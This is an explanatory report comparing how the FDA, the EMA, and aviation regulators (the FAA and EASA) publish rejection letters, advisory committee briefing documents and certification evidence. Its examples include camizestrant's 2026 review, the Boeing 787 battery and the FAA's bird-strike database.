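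Once the FDA publishes a rejection letter, anyone can compare it with the company's press release. Debevoise's *FDA’s Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters (“CRLs”)* (2026), a law firm's advice to drug companies, warns that investors and enforcement agencies may cite any discrepancy in a complaint. This gives companies a strong reason to describe the FDA's letters more fully in their press releases.

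Disc Medicine responded to the FDA's practice by publishing its own letter in February 2026, when it announced that the agency had rejected bitopertin, its drug for a rare disease. According to BioSpace, its chief executive, John Quisel, told investors that he saw this level of openness as "a new standard". Ritu Baral, an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen, said in BioSpace's *Unnamed pharma files citizen petition targeting FDA's trove of rejection letters* that publishing the letters provided "guardrails" for smaller companies with less experienced managers.

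This evidence is still weak. Disc is only one company, and it was proud of what it had done. Analysts mainly follow companies with publicly traded shares, which were already more open than private ones about applications that the FDA refused to review. The obvious test would be to repeat Lurie's comparison with letters from 2025 and 2026. Nobody seems to have done this yet, although outsiders can now do it without the FDA's help.

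Publishing the letters may also make companies less candid with the FDA. Temkin said in June that she was already seeing "a lot of retrenchment" in meetings between companies and the agency, because companies worried about what the minutes would record and whether the FDA might publish those next. She opposes the policy and offered no figures, but her explanation is plausible. Companies have to submit data to get a drug approved, but they have more choice about how frankly they discuss its weaknesses beforehand.

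Investors are probably the first to benefit. They can sell shares within minutes of a rejection letter's publication, whereas the letter rarely changes a patient's treatment that day because the patient could not buy the unapproved drug anyway. In BioSpace's *Wall Street the Main Beneficiary of FDA’s Real-Time CRL Disclosures*, experts questioned whether helping investors was the FDA's job. Gottlieb had the same doubt.

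The FDA acknowledges this benefit in its announcements, which mention investors and capital markets alongside patients. Publication is also useful to people other than investors. Someone deciding whether to join a trial of a rejected drug has good reason to read the letter, as does a doctor who already prescribes the drug for another condition. Reporters can look for patterns across letters, as Pink Sheet did when it asked whether a cluster of rejections means that the FDA has become less flexible about drugs for rare diseases. But few of these readers need the letter within a day, and a delay of two or three weeks would do them little harm, so the case for speed rests largely on the benefit to investors.

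### Advance notice to the company

A short delay matters because Covington mainly petitioned for predisclosure notice. The FDA already gives companies this notice before it releases their records under FOIA, and a company that disagrees with the FDA has a few days to go to court. Covington wanted a similar process for letters the FDA publishes on its own initiative, with 10 days for the company to object and a written explanation if the FDA overruled it.

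The company knows best which details it has kept private, so it can catch mistakes that an FDA reviewer would miss. Notice would also give it time to prepare its own account, which would partly meet Capricor's complaint. Covington claimed that notice would reduce the burden on FDA staff. Dickos and Butler otherwise like the idea, but did not see how it would do this, since the staff would still have to propose the redactions and then argue about them.

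Gottlieb had been unable to overcome that burden, and the letters published since September 2025 give a rough idea of its size. If all 89 letters in the September batch were still among the 127 that Covington counted, the FDA had added 38 in about seven months, or about five a month. The agency evidently managed this, though Covington would say it did so by redacting carelessly. Morrison thinks the policy's survival depends on whether the FDA can redact letters quickly and consistently.

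Kroetsch worries that, given notice, companies will fight hardest to remove the FDA's reasoning, which is the most valuable part of the letter. Threatening a lawsuit could help them succeed, because an understaffed agency may prefer blacking out a paragraph to defending it in court. This threat is somewhat limited because, as Dickos and Butler note, a company would find it hard to hide the existence of its application through a public lawsuit.

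### Refusals and withdrawals in Europe

EU law requires the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses drugs for the European Union, to publish its refusals and the reasons for them. If a company withdraws its application before the agency reaches an opinion, the EMA must publish any assessment report it has already prepared, after removing commercially confidential information. Publication is therefore a routine final step in handling an application, and a new head of the agency could not simply suspend it.

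*Clinical evidence deficiencies drive CHMP negative opinions and pre-opinion withdrawals* examined 47 applications for new medicines that failed at the EMA between 2021 and 2025. The agency's expert committee rejected 16, and companies withdrew the other 31 before it gave an opinion. If the EMA did not also have to report on withdrawals, companies could hide most failures by withdrawing before the committee's opinion.

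Because the reports go back many years, researchers can use them to study more than single drugs. Hitsch and Seifert (2026), in *Critical analysis of withdrawn drug applications in marketing authorization procedures*, covered withdrawals from 2006 to 2024. *Concordance between European medicine agency good clinical practice inspections and medical literature* screened 285 reports on refused or withdrawn drugs, found 57 that mentioned an inspection of a clinical trial, and checked whether the journal articles about those trials acknowledged the inspectors' findings. This check was possible only because the EMA had published those findings.

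The FDA and the EMA also write for different readers. The FDA addresses its letter to a company that already knows the application in detail, and the public gets a redacted copy. The EMA writes a narrative report for outside readers, usually with a short question-and-answer document. The legal scholar Gabriela Lenarczyk and colleagues call the FDA's letters "raw and granular but redacted" and the European reports "more narrative and synthesized", in a paper described by Craven (2026) in *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters*. The European reports are easier to follow, but readers have to trust the EMA's choice of what to include, whereas the FDA's letters show what the regulator told the company, apart from the redactions.

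The EMA lets applicants propose redactions for commercial confidentiality, but applicants must justify them and the agency makes the final decision. Citeline's *Big Win For EMA On Transparency* reported that the EU's top court rejected companies' challenges to the agency's policy of giving outsiders access to almost all of a drug's file after authorization, and held that clinical study reports are not presumptively confidential. The American regulation starts from a presumption of confidentiality.

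Europe used to be less open with documents that people have to request. The French drug bulletin Prescrire found that between 2005 and 2008 the EMA systematically refused to give it major documents containing companies' clinical data.

### Lenarczyk's proposals for the FDA

Lenarczyk and her colleagues argue in the *Journal of Law and the Biosciences* (2026) that the FDA should keep publishing its letters but adopt several of the European safeguards. Under their proposal, the FDA would commit, in guidance or a regulation, to posting each letter within a fixed time. It would also set redaction standards based on existing law, and publish a short, neutral summary of its reasons whenever redactions made a letter unreadable.

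The proposal also includes a brief notice period, during which a company would have to identify each proposed redaction by page and line and explain why the passage was a trade secret or confidential commercial information. A general objection to publication would not be enough, which should make it harder for companies to remove the FDA's reasoning wholesale.

| | FDA practice since 2025 | Covington's request | EMA | Lenarczyk's proposal |
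| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company's chance to respond | None before release | 10 days to object | Proposes redactions | Short notice period |
| What the company must provide | Nothing | An objection on confidentiality grounds | A justification for its redactions | A reason for each passage, by page and line |
| Who decides | FDA | FDA, with written reasons and time for the company to sue | EMA | FDA |

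Lenarczyk told Craven that deadlines, summaries and a log of updates were mainly a matter of workflow and resources. Older letters about drugs that never reached the market would take more work, so she and her colleagues suggest starting with a pilot on the most prominent applications. A fixed deadline would have made the pauses of 2026 easier to see because anyone could have counted the days since a rejection. If the FDA had set the deadline by regulation, it would also have had to justify missing it.

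None of this would protect the policy if a court held that the FDA may not release the letters at all. In August, Lenarczyk was "cautiously optimistic" because the agency had asked Congress for explicit authority and was planning its rule. Neither the authority nor the rule seems to have been in place by November, when the releases apparently stopped again.

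## FDA advisory committee briefing documents

Advisory committee meetings are the only established US procedure that makes FDA reviewers' doubts about a drug public before the agency decides on it. The FDA publishes rejection letters only afterwards, if at all. For some drugs, it holds a public meeting at which a committee of outside experts discusses the product and gives non-binding advice. Members receive briefing documents beforehand, in which FDA staff and the drug's sponsor each give their view of the evidence. A 1972 law entitles the public to see most of what the members see.

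### The public's right to the committee's papers

The Federal Advisory Committee Act covers groups of outsiders that advise federal agencies. Section 10(b) lets the public see the "working papers, drafts, studies, agenda, or other documents" that an agency gives a committee (govinfo). This access is subject to the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), so the agency can still remove whatever a FOIA exemption protects, including confidential commercial information under Exemption 4.

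The section sets no deadline, so materials could come out too late for anyone to use them to influence the meeting. FDA's *Disclosure of Materials Provided to Advisory Committees* (1999) set the timing for drugs. From January 1, 2000, the agency would release the materials before or at the meeting "whenever practicable". It relied on an exception in its secrecy regulation that allows the release of selected data about a pending application. The FDA could therefore publish its staff's criticisms of an unapproved drug if it took the drug to a committee, even though the same regulation kept rejection letters secret.

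### The 2008 timetable

The current procedure comes from FDA's *Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008), a guidance document that binds neither the agency nor sponsors. It sets one timetable for sponsors that accept full publication of their briefing document and another for those that want parts withheld.

| Business days before the meeting | Sponsor accepts full publication | Sponsor wants parts withheld |
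| --- | --- | --- |
| 55 | FDA notifies the sponsor | FDA notifies the sponsor |
| 42 | | Sponsor submits a complete and a redacted version |
| 34 to 29 | | FDA responds to the redactions, and the two sides discuss them |
| 28 | | FDA gives its final decision on the redactions |
| 22 | Sponsor submits its document | Sponsor submits the final versions |
| 21 to 14 | FDA sends the full materials to members and shows the sponsor its own document | Same |
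| 13 to 9 | Sponsor can object to what the FDA's document reveals | Same |
| 7 | FDA gives its final decision on its own document | Same |
| 2 or more | FDA posts both documents | Same |

A sponsor that waives confidentiality gets four more weeks to write its briefing document. A sponsor that wants redactions must explain in detail why each passage is exempt from disclosure.

If the two sides still disagree, the sponsor can ask a federal court to block the release. The FDA will then hold back the disputed information and may postpone the meeting until the matter is resolved. A postponement would usually hurt the sponsor more than the FDA, since the sponsor is waiting to sell the drug. The right to sue therefore probably threatens publication less than it seems to.

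The timetable gives sponsors much the same chance to object that Covington's petition sought for rejection letters. The FDA noted in 2008 that its formal rule on predisclosure notice did not apply to briefing materials, because nobody had requested them, but it made the timetable at least as generous. The agency can evidently give notice and still publish on time when it starts 11 weeks ahead, but this would be harder with a letter it wants to publish within days.

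Committee members receive the materials at least 14 business days before the meeting, while the public may get them only two business days before. That is enough time for a reporter or a stock analyst, but a patient group that wants to check the statistics before speaking at the meeting will struggle.

### What the FDA releases and withholds

The FDA normally releases these parts of the briefing materials:

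- summaries of safety and effectiveness data, including side effects
- written analysis of those data
- trial protocols (the plans for how to run the trials) and statistical analyses
- proposed labeling, such as doses and warnings
- anything the sponsor has already made public.

It normally withholds:

- raw data, meaning complete sets of patient records or line-by-line listings
- manufacturing processes and quality control
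- product formulas that are not in the labeling
- supplier names, customer lists and production costs
- details that would invade someone's privacy.

The FDA described neither list as complete or absolute, but the general distinction is clear, and it lets readers follow the agency's reasoning about a trial. The FDA has struggled to separate its criticisms from what the company told it in rejection letters. It mostly doesn't have to do so in briefing documents, because it treats a trial's design and summary results as publishable once they bear on the question before the committee. It acknowledged that some of this information might count as confidential earlier in a drug's development.

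A sponsor can still get a summary redacted by showing that its release would probably cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court discarded that test for FOIA's Exemption 4 in 2019, but the change may matter little for briefing materials. A sponsor knows from the start that the committee will discuss its data publicly, so it can hardly argue that the FDA promised to keep them private.

Committee members receive the complete version, including the exempt passages, but the FDA tells them in writing not to discuss those passages in open session. The sponsor should not discuss them there either, because it has claimed that they are secret. A member's vote could therefore depend partly on information that the audience never hears. The FDA limits this risk by publishing the summaries and withholding mainly material that is not the subject of the meeting, though it also withholds raw data,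 which do concern that subject.

### Camizestrant: from briefing document to approval

AstraZeneca's breast cancer pill camizestrant went through the whole process in 2026. Many patients with advanced breast cancer start treatment with an aromatase inhibitor, which lowers the body's estrogen, and a second drug called a CDK4/6 inhibitor. Some tumors develop a mutation in the ESR1 gene that makes them resistant to the aromatase inhibitor. A blood test can detect the mutation before a scan shows the cancer growing, and AstraZeneca proposed replacing the aromatase inhibitor with camizestrant at that earlier point.

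Its main trial, SERENA-6, tested patients' blood every two to three months. When the mutation appeared in a patient whose cancer had not progressed, investigators randomly assigned the patient to switch to camizestrant or stay on the old treatment. The median time until the cancer progressed or the patient died was 16 months for those who switched and 9.2 months for those who did not.

The FDA (2026) posted the briefing document on April 28, two days before the meeting. It was a joint document, with passages headed "The Applicant's Position" and "The FDA's Position" under each topic, and it carried the label for full public release. The two sides disagreed on several important points:

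- **Benefit.** AstraZeneca called the delay in progression clinically meaningful. FDA staff objected that the trial did not compare switching at the mutation with switching at progression, which is when doctors normally change treatment. Patients in the control group could not get camizestrant even after their cancer progressed. If the drug holds the cancer back for several months whenever a patient starts it, SERENA-6 would show an advantage for switching early even if waiting were just as good.
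- **Survival.** AstraZeneca noted that the drug had no adverse effect on overall survival. The staff replied that the survival data were immature, that the final analysis would not come until about 2028, and that the trial might be too small to show a difference even then.
- **Heart rhythm.** AstraZeneca saw no evidence that camizestrant causes dangerous rhythms. The staff thought the data insufficient and described a patient in an earlier trial who had a life-threatening arrhythmia while taking it with ribociclib, one of the CDK4/6 inhibitors. They attributed the event to the drug, contrary to the company's assessment.
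- **Quality of life.** AstraZeneca reported that switching delayed a decline in patients' overall quality of life by more than a year. The staff considered this unreliable, partly because fewer than 55% of eligible patients in the control group completed the questionnaires after week 20.

AstraZeneca and the FDA staff also disagreed about their earlier conversations. AstraZeneca wrote that the FDA had "generally agreed" with its plans for the trial in 2021. The staff added that they had told the company at the time to justify switching treatment before progression. Readers of the press releases in Lurie's study had only the company's account, but the FDA could correct an incomplete account in the same briefing document, months before it decided on the drug.

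FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Oncologic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2026) recorded about 1,850 attendees, including those online. The committee voted six to three that the trial had not demonstrated a clinically meaningful benefit. Those who voted no mostly gave the same reasons as the staff, that a survival benefit was unproven and that the trial did not answer whether earlier treatment was better. "If there were an OS [overall survival] benefit, I would have voted yes," said Stanley Lipkowitz of the National Cancer Institute, as quoted in BioSpace's *AstraZeneca’s breast cancer pill hit with review delay after negative adcomm vote*.

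The vote is weaker support for the staff's view than it appears, because the staff had framed the issues and written the question. The draft question in the briefing document asked whether the benefits outweighed the risks. The final question asked only about benefit, the point the staff had pressed hardest. Still, the three members who voted yes had read the same criticisms and reached a different view. They thought that delaying progression, and perhaps chemotherapy, was worthwhile in itself.

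About a month later, the FDA extended its review to consider additional data. On September 4, the FDA (2026) granted camizestrant accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious condition on the basis of an early measure of benefit. The agency acknowledged that it was still unconfirmed whether acting on the mutation, rather than waiting for the disease to progress, gave patients a meaningful benefit, and it required further studies to find out. This had been the staff's main objection in April, so readers of the briefing document could see that the FDA had approved the drug without resolving it.

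Ten days after the approval, *AstraZeneca’s newly approved pill fails frontline breast cancer study* (Alvarado, 2026) reported that the drug had failed in a separate trial as a first treatment. That trial tested a different use, so it does not settle when patients with the mutation should switch.

### How often the FDA calls a meeting

Most drugs never go to a committee, and the FDA usually decides whether to call a meeting. It has traditionally called them for important new types of drug or difficult decisions. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees*, the FDA referred 55% of the drugs it approved in 2010 to a committee, but only 6% of those it approved in 2021. These percentages exclude drugs that went to a committee but were never approved, but they show that public review had become rare for drugs reaching the market well before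 the second Trump administration.

The number of meetings then fell sharply in 2025. *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings* (Lawrence, STAT, 2026) counted 14 that year, down from 38 in 2024 and 29 in 2023. But the investment bank Jefferies counted only seven, according to BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*.

The two figures measure different things. STAT's total covers all of the FDA's roughly 30 advisory committees, including those for vaccines and medical devices. The vaccine committee, for example, met in October 2025 to choose strains for the coming season. Jefferies looked at decisions on particular drugs and seems to have counted applications instead of meetings. The cancer committee considered four applications at one meeting in May, and committees considered three other drugs that year, for a total of seven.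 So the public probably saw briefing materials on about seven drug applications in 2025, from fewer than seven meetings.

The FDA also went against its advisers more often. A 2023 study found that it had followed 97% of votes in favor and 67% of votes against. In 2025 it went against three of the seven votes that Jefferies counted, compared with 16% of votes from 2020 to 2024. Seven votes are too few to establish a trend, but two of those three decisions were approvals after a negative vote, as was the approval of camizestrant in 2026.

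### The case against the meetings

George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug center, said in September 2025 that the agency "would like to get away" from advisory committee meetings on individual drugs. In KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*, he said the meetings took a tremendous amount of work for both the company and the FDA, and were redundant now that the agency published its complete response letters. He wanted committees to spend their time on questions that affect many companies, such as how to measure whether a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy works.

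Peter Lurie replied that the FDA uses a letter to explain why it rejected a drug, whereas it holds a meeting to get advice before it decides. A bigger problem for Tidmarsh's argument is that the FDA sends these letters only when it declines to approve an application. If the agency had approved camizestrant without a meeting, it would have had no letter to publish, and the public could not have read the staff's doubts until after the approval.

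Tidmarsh was right that general questions deserve attention. Settling how to measure benefit in Duchenne, for example, would help every company working on the disease. But a meeting on that question would not require the FDA to publish its staff's view of any particular drug.

In March 2026 a senior FDA official, speaking anonymously at a press conference, called the committees costly and slow. He added that panelists "do not do their homework" and that some might have conflicts of interest. A health department spokesman said industry leaders had also complained about the time and cost.

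Preparing for an advisory committee meeting can be expensive. Sydnexis, which was developing a treatment for myopia, told STAT that it had spent millions on consultants, mock meetings and other preparations by the time the FDA called off its meeting in August 2025. The agency rejected the drug two months later. Even so, the company objected to the cancellation, and several others have publicly asked for meetings. The process may also be slow partly because in April 2025 the health department fired most of the staff who knew how to run the meetings.

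GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, examined conflicts of interest at 17 meetings held between 2018 and 2025 by the committees that discuss opioids. The FDA invited an average of 29 members per meeting. Its checks for conflicts led to 15 recusals, and it granted one waiver for a financial conflict. Outsiders cannot tell how strict the checks were, because the FDA has not published how it decides what counts as a conflict, and the guidance that Congress required on this is more than 13 years late.

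The Trump administration organized a press conference so that an anonymous official could criticize UniQure's experimental treatment for Huntington's disease. Like a briefing document, the press conference made the FDA's doubts public before a decision, but without a document that anyone could check or a named official behind the criticism. Holly Fernandez Lynch, a bioethicist and lawyer at the University of Pennsylvania, thought an advisory committee meeting would have been the best way to handle the dispute. The company could have answered there, in front of the same audience.

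### Expert panels outside the Act

The FDA has also sought outside advice in public without using its committees. It held five "expert panels" in 2025, on subjects such as hormone therapy for menopause and antidepressants in pregnancy. FDA officials told the GAO that these panels were not subject to the Federal Advisory Committee Act. If the officials are right, section 10(b) does not entitle the public to the panels' papers.

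The argument depends on a 1993 appeals court decision, which held that the Act applies when an agency asks people for advice "as a group, and not as a collection of individuals". At the hormone therapy panel in July 2025, the speakers gave separate presentations, and the FDA did not ask them to deliberate together or make a joint recommendation. Diana Zuckerman, whose nonprofit studies health policy, attended and said the public had no opportunity to review materials or comment.

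Two Harvard researchers, Joseph Daval and Aaron Kesselheim, argue that the FDA is exploiting a loophole with its recent expert panels, according to *Experts argue recent FDA expert panels may violate FACA requirements* (Craven, 2026). They say the panels look like advisory committees and lend decisions the same legitimacy, but many speakers seem to have been chosen because their views were already known to match the leadership's. Makary later said that the decision to remove the boxed warnings from hormone therapies was "based on" one of the panels. Daval and Kesselheim think a court might therefore treat such a panel as a committee despite its format.

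That seems plausible, but the FDA has the advantage under the 1993 test as long as it doesn't ask for collective advice. Genevieve Kanter, a University of Southern California researcher who studies the committees, said people who follow the FDA generally agree that the panels are probably unlawful. She doubted that anyone had enough to gain from suing. She thought a successful suit would lead to better transparency and conflict-of-interest checks, but that the FDA could still use panels to justify decisions it had already made.

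Daval and Kesselheim also point out that the law requires the FDA to convene committees on new drugs "regularly and at appropriate intervals". A court could perhaps order the agency to hold some meetings on this basis, but it would be much harder to argue that the phrase requires a meeting on any particular drug.

### The 2026 restart

The camizestrant meeting ended a nine-month gap in meetings on drug applications. Rob Albarano, a consultant quoted in BioSpace's *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a ‘narrow restart’*, said beforehand that one scheduled meeting did not signal a lasting change. More meetings followed. In late July, the gene therapy committee met to vote on treatments for Duchenne muscular dystrophy and melanoma, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*.

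A meeting on peptides the same month showed that publishing the materials does not make the advice independent. Peptides are short chains of amino acids, and some unapproved ones are popular with followers of Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. The FDA posted the materials on June 29, more than three weeks before the meeting. That day, Perrone (2026) reported in *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals* that some members had ties to the products. Fidler (2026) later reported in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* that the panel had narrowly supported wider use of four peptides despite a lack of substantive evidence for their benefits and safety. Early publication let outsiders challenge the panel's makeup before the vote but gave them no power to change it.

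Control over membership has become more political. Three officials told STAT that the White House now has to approve new committee members, which career staff used to do. On September 30 the FDA (2026) began a nationwide drive to recruit more members. *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* (Bascom and Cooper, 2026) reported on December 1 that Sara Brenner will be the next acting commissioner, the third person to lead the agency this year. How many drugs the committees review will depend partly on her.

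## What aviation certification bodies publish about a new aircraft

An airline cannot carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until an aviation authority approves the design. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) grant this approval by issuing a type certificate. They publish the requirements a design has to meet and their decision that it meets them, but very little of the evidence behind that decision. Aircraft certification has no counterpart to the FDA's advisory committee briefing documents.

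### From application to type certificate

After a manufacturer applies, the FAA and the manufacturer agree on the certification basis, the list of rules the design must meet. Existing rules cover most of an ordinary airliner. If a novel feature falls outside them, the FAA writes a new requirement, called a special condition. If a feature does not literally comply with a rule, the FAA can make a finding of equivalent safety, which accepts the feature because the design compensates in another way, or it can grant an exemption.

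The manufacturer then proposes a means of compliance for each rule, such as a test or a calculation, and carries it out. FAA engineers check only some of the results. Elias (2021), in *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*, notes that Congress has encouraged the agency to delegate certification work to the manufacturers' employees.

| Step | Main record | Public? |
| --- | --- | --- |
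| Application | Manufacturer's application | No |
| Choosing the rules | Issue paper justifying the certification basis | Only the resulting list, in the data sheet |
| Covering novel features | Special condition | Yes, with reasons and usually a chance to comment |
| Allowing departures from a rule | Equivalent-safety memo or exemption | Yes |
| Agreeing on proof | Compliance checklist and issue papers | Mostly no, though general methods are |
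| Supplying proof | Test reports and safety analyses | No |
| Approval | Type certificate and data sheet | Yes |
| Correcting later problems | Airworthiness directive | Yes |

The type certificate data sheet gives basic facts about an aircraft, such as its approved engines and speed limits, and lists the certification basis, which is the set of requirements that applied to it. An outsider can't tell from the sheet by what margin the aircraft passed any of them.

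The FAA is much more open about problems that appear in service. An airworthiness directive orders owners to correct an unsafe condition, so the agency must identify the aircraft, the danger and the remedy. In *Airworthiness Directives; Dassault Aviation Airplanes* (2026), the FAA reported that two main electrical supplies on a Falcon 2000EX business jet had failed simultaneously after flap extension on approach, and it ordered a change to the flight manual. Manufacturers still keep some of the detail. For a Boeing directive that took effect in January 2026, the FAA (2025) kept an open docket with its reasons and any comments, but referred readers to Boeing for the company's technical material.

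### Issue papers and equivalent-safety memos

FAA staff once handled difficult certification questions in conversations and letters, and no one noticed until late in a project that many were still unresolved. They now use issue papers, following the FAA's *Standardized Procedures for Usage of Issue Papers* (2014). In each paper, staff describe the problem and the positions of the FAA and the applicant, then write a conclusion after trying to reach agreement. They must close every paper before the FAA grants the certificate.

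An FAA issue paper resembles the FDA's briefing document on camizestrant in layout, but the FAA does not publish it before deciding. The FAA treats an open issue paper as internal deliberation, exempt from FOIA. It may release a closed one after consulting the applicant to ensure that it has redacted proprietary information "to the applicant's satisfaction". Manufacturers therefore have more control over redactions than Covington requested for its drug-company client.

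Most issue papers concern means of compliance, so they contain the arguments about what counts as proof. If staff write the same paper for many projects, the FAA considers the policy mature enough to publish, for instance in an advisory circular. The FAA can then turn what it worked out privately with one company into public guidance without revealing that company's details. Kroetsch suggested a similar compromise for the FDA's unpublished "case law". This approach reveals least about the most novel designs, because questions that have come up only once remain unpublished.

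The FAA is more open about findings of equivalent safety. The negotiation still takes place in an issue paper, but staff also write a separate memo for publication. The memo must identify the rule, describe the features that compensate for not meeting it, and explain why the result is as safe as the rule intended. Staff must leave out proprietary information when they write it, so it doesn't need heavy redaction later. Suppose a rule required a mechanical gauge and a manufacturer wanted to use two electronic sensors instead. The memo could explain why two independent sensors are as safe as the gauge without including a circuit diagram.

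### The Boeing 787 battery

The battery rules for the Boeing 787 show how much a special condition reveals. Boeing applied for the type certificate in March 2003 and planned to use large lithium-ion batteries. The FAA had written its existing rules with nickel-cadmium and lead-acid batteries in mind.

Under the FAA's procedure, staff draft a special condition in an issue paper and close the paper before they prepare the public notice. Outsiders can therefore comment only after the agency has heard from the manufacturer and settled on a wording. The FAA published its proposal for the 787 on April 30, 2007. It explained that lithium-ion batteries can overheat if overcharged and that some contain flammable liquid, and proposed nine requirements. One required the design to preclude "self-sustaining, uncontrolled increases in temperature or pressure", and another concerned the build-up of explosive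 or toxic gases.

The Air Line Pilots Association, a pilots' union, wanted the crew to be able to apply an extinguishing agent to a battery fire. The FAA declined, replying that other ways of controlling a fire, such as fireproof containment, would be adequate. It published this exchange with the final text on October 11, 2007.

A competitor reading the notice would have learned that Boeing was using lithium-ion batteries and which hazards worried the FAA, but almost nothing about how Boeing had built the battery or how it knew that a fault in one cell would not spread to the next.

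The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 787 in August 2011. On January 7, 2013, a battery caught fire in a Japan Airlines 787 parked in Boston. Nine days later, after a battery failed on another 787 in Japan, the FAA issued an airworthiness directive grounding all US-operated 787s. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, concluded in 2014 that a short circuit in one cell of the Boston battery had caused neighboring cells to overheat. It found that Boeing had not designed for the worst effects of such a short circuit, and that the FAA had failed to notice this during certification.

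The published requirement prohibited this kind of runaway heating. The mistake was in the analysis Boeing used to show that the battery complied, and the public could not read about that analysis until accident investigators described it. No one can know whether an outside battery expert would have caught the mistake, but the pilots' union could comment only on the wording of the requirement and could not check whether the battery met it.

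### Evidence that stays with the manufacturer

Some certification evidence never reaches the FAA's files. In *Protection of Voluntarily Submitted Information* (2001), the FAA responded to a lawyer who had struggled to get information about the certification of a large aircraft. The agency explained that manufacturers keep much of the data and make it available for inspection, so anyone suing over an accident has to request it from the manufacturer. FOIA is of little use here because it covers only an agency's own records.

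Public access to the means of compliance a manufacturer submits depends largely on who developed the method. The FAA and standards organizations publish accepted methods that any applicant can use. A method a company developed for its own aircraft may be confidential commercial information. The Department of Justice's *Flyers Rts. Educ. Fund, Inc. v. FAA* (2023) summarizes a lawsuit over the Boeing 737 MAX in which an appeals court held that Boeing's private methods were not "secret law", because no regulation required the FAA to accept them for any other aircraft.

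This is a reasonable account of what binds other manufacturers. But a method used only once matters as much to passengers as one the whole industry uses, and fewer people have checked it.

### EASA practice

EASA follows much the same sequence. It records its discussions with a manufacturer in certification review items, its counterpart to issue papers, and does not routinely publish them. It does publish data sheets and, for many large aircraft, an explanatory note with the text of the special conditions and equivalent safety findings. It also invites comments on proposed special conditions through its website.

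Europeans can request unpublished documents under the EU's law on access to documents, which protects commercial interests unless an overriding public interest requires disclosure. FOIA's Exemption 4 has no public-interest test, so American requesters cannot make this argument. Even in Europe the argument is hard to win, because requesters have to show why the public needs a document they have not read.

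EASA has been more open about electric air taxis. In 2019 it published a special condition for small vertical-takeoff aircraft as a class, and in 2020 it began seeking public comment on proposed means of compliance. The FAA initially wrote separate criteria for individual aircraft, such as Joby Aviation's, and published general guidance in 2025. EASA's approach shows that a regulator can publish how it will judge an unfamiliar technology before approving any products, though each company's test results remain confidential.

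### Safety data that companies give voluntarily

Regulators also want information that nobody has to give them, such as reports of pilot errors that caused no accident. A 1996 law, section 40123 of title 49 of the U.S. Code, lets the FAA promise to keep such information secret. The agency first has to find that disclosure would discourage people from providing the information, that receiving it helps the FAA with safety or security, and that withholding it is consistent with the FAA's safety and security duties. The current text, *Protection of voluntarily submitted information*, also binds third parties that receive the information from the FAA.

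The FAA applies the law through part 193 of its regulations. It normally makes the required findings (listed in eCFR's *What does it mean for the FAA to designate information as protected?*) for a whole reporting program before the reports arrive, so that companies know what they are agreeing to. It protects airline employees' reports under the Aviation Safety Action Program this way. The FAA's *Rotor Manufacturing Induced Anomaly Database* (2003) proposed the same for manufacturing data on rotor anomalies.

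The promise has several exceptions. The FAA may disclose protected information:

- to explain a new rule or policy, but only in summary and without names
- to correct a safety or security problem that would otherwise continue
- for a criminal investigation or prosecution
- to comply with a law on warning the public of threats to aviation.

The FAA can write further exceptions into a particular program. Part 193 protects only the voluntary report, so it does not protect a separate report of the same incident by air traffic controllers. It also does not cover what a manufacturer submits to obtain a type certificate, because that submission is not voluntary.

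The main argument for this secrecy is that reporting would stop without it, and in 2001 the FAA had some evidence for this. Airlines were analyzing flight recorder data to spot dangerous trends. They let FAA staff inspect the results but not take the data away, because FOIA might then apply to it. An actual refusal is better evidence than a threat to refuse, though it does not show that the airlines would have refused forever.

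News organizations and other critics objected that the public needed to see how the FAA was handling safety problems. One commenter called it paternalistic to withhold data because people might misinterpret it. The FAA agreed that the risk of misinterpretation was not a sufficient reason by itself, but said companies' fear of it would still stop them from reporting. When others asked the FAA to make reporting compulsory, it answered that companies tend to report exactly what a rule requires "and nothing more".

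That answer is plausible, but the legal test is not demanding. The FAA reads "inhibit" to mean "discourage", so it does not have to show that companies would stop reporting altogether.

### Bird strikes as a test of the argument

The FAA had collected voluntary reports of collisions between aircraft and wildlife since 1990 and had assured those who submitted them that it would not make them public. The FAA's *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program*, published on March 19, 2009, proposed giving the database formal protection under part 193. The agency claimed "a direct correlation" between protecting voluntary safety data and receiving it, and worried that airports would report less if raw figures made them look dangerous.

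The NTSB had supported part 193 in 2001 but opposed using it to keep bird-strike data secret. Nolan Law Group's *Proposal To Keep Data On Bird Strikes Secret Rebuffed* (2020) quotes the NTSB's objection that secrecy would make valid comparisons among airports impossible. Most of the 47 comments also opposed the proposal, which the FAA dropped in its *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program; National Wildlife Aircraft Hazard Database* (2009). The FAA then decided it could release the data without jeopardizing safety, according to AviationPros' *FAA Bird Strike Database Will Be Available to Public On Friday* (2009). It put all but a few private details of the database online on April 24, 2009, five weeks after proposing to keep the data secret.

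The FAA received 7,666 wildlife strike reports in 2007. The annual number rose to 11,399 in 2013, according to AIN's *Wildlife Strike Reports Continue to Increase*, and to 22,372 in 2024, according to the FAA's *Wildlife Strikes to Civil Aircraft in the United States, 1990–2024* (2025).

Those totals could have risen because there were more birds or flights. A better measure is the share of strikes that people reported. Avionics Today's *FAA Wildlife Strike Report Sees Increased Reporting* (2015) describes a study for the FAA that put this share at 42% in 2004–2008 and 47% in 2009–2013. The average weight of reported birds also fell by 64% between 2000 and 2024, which the FAA interprets as a sign that people now report strikes by small birds, which seldom do damage.

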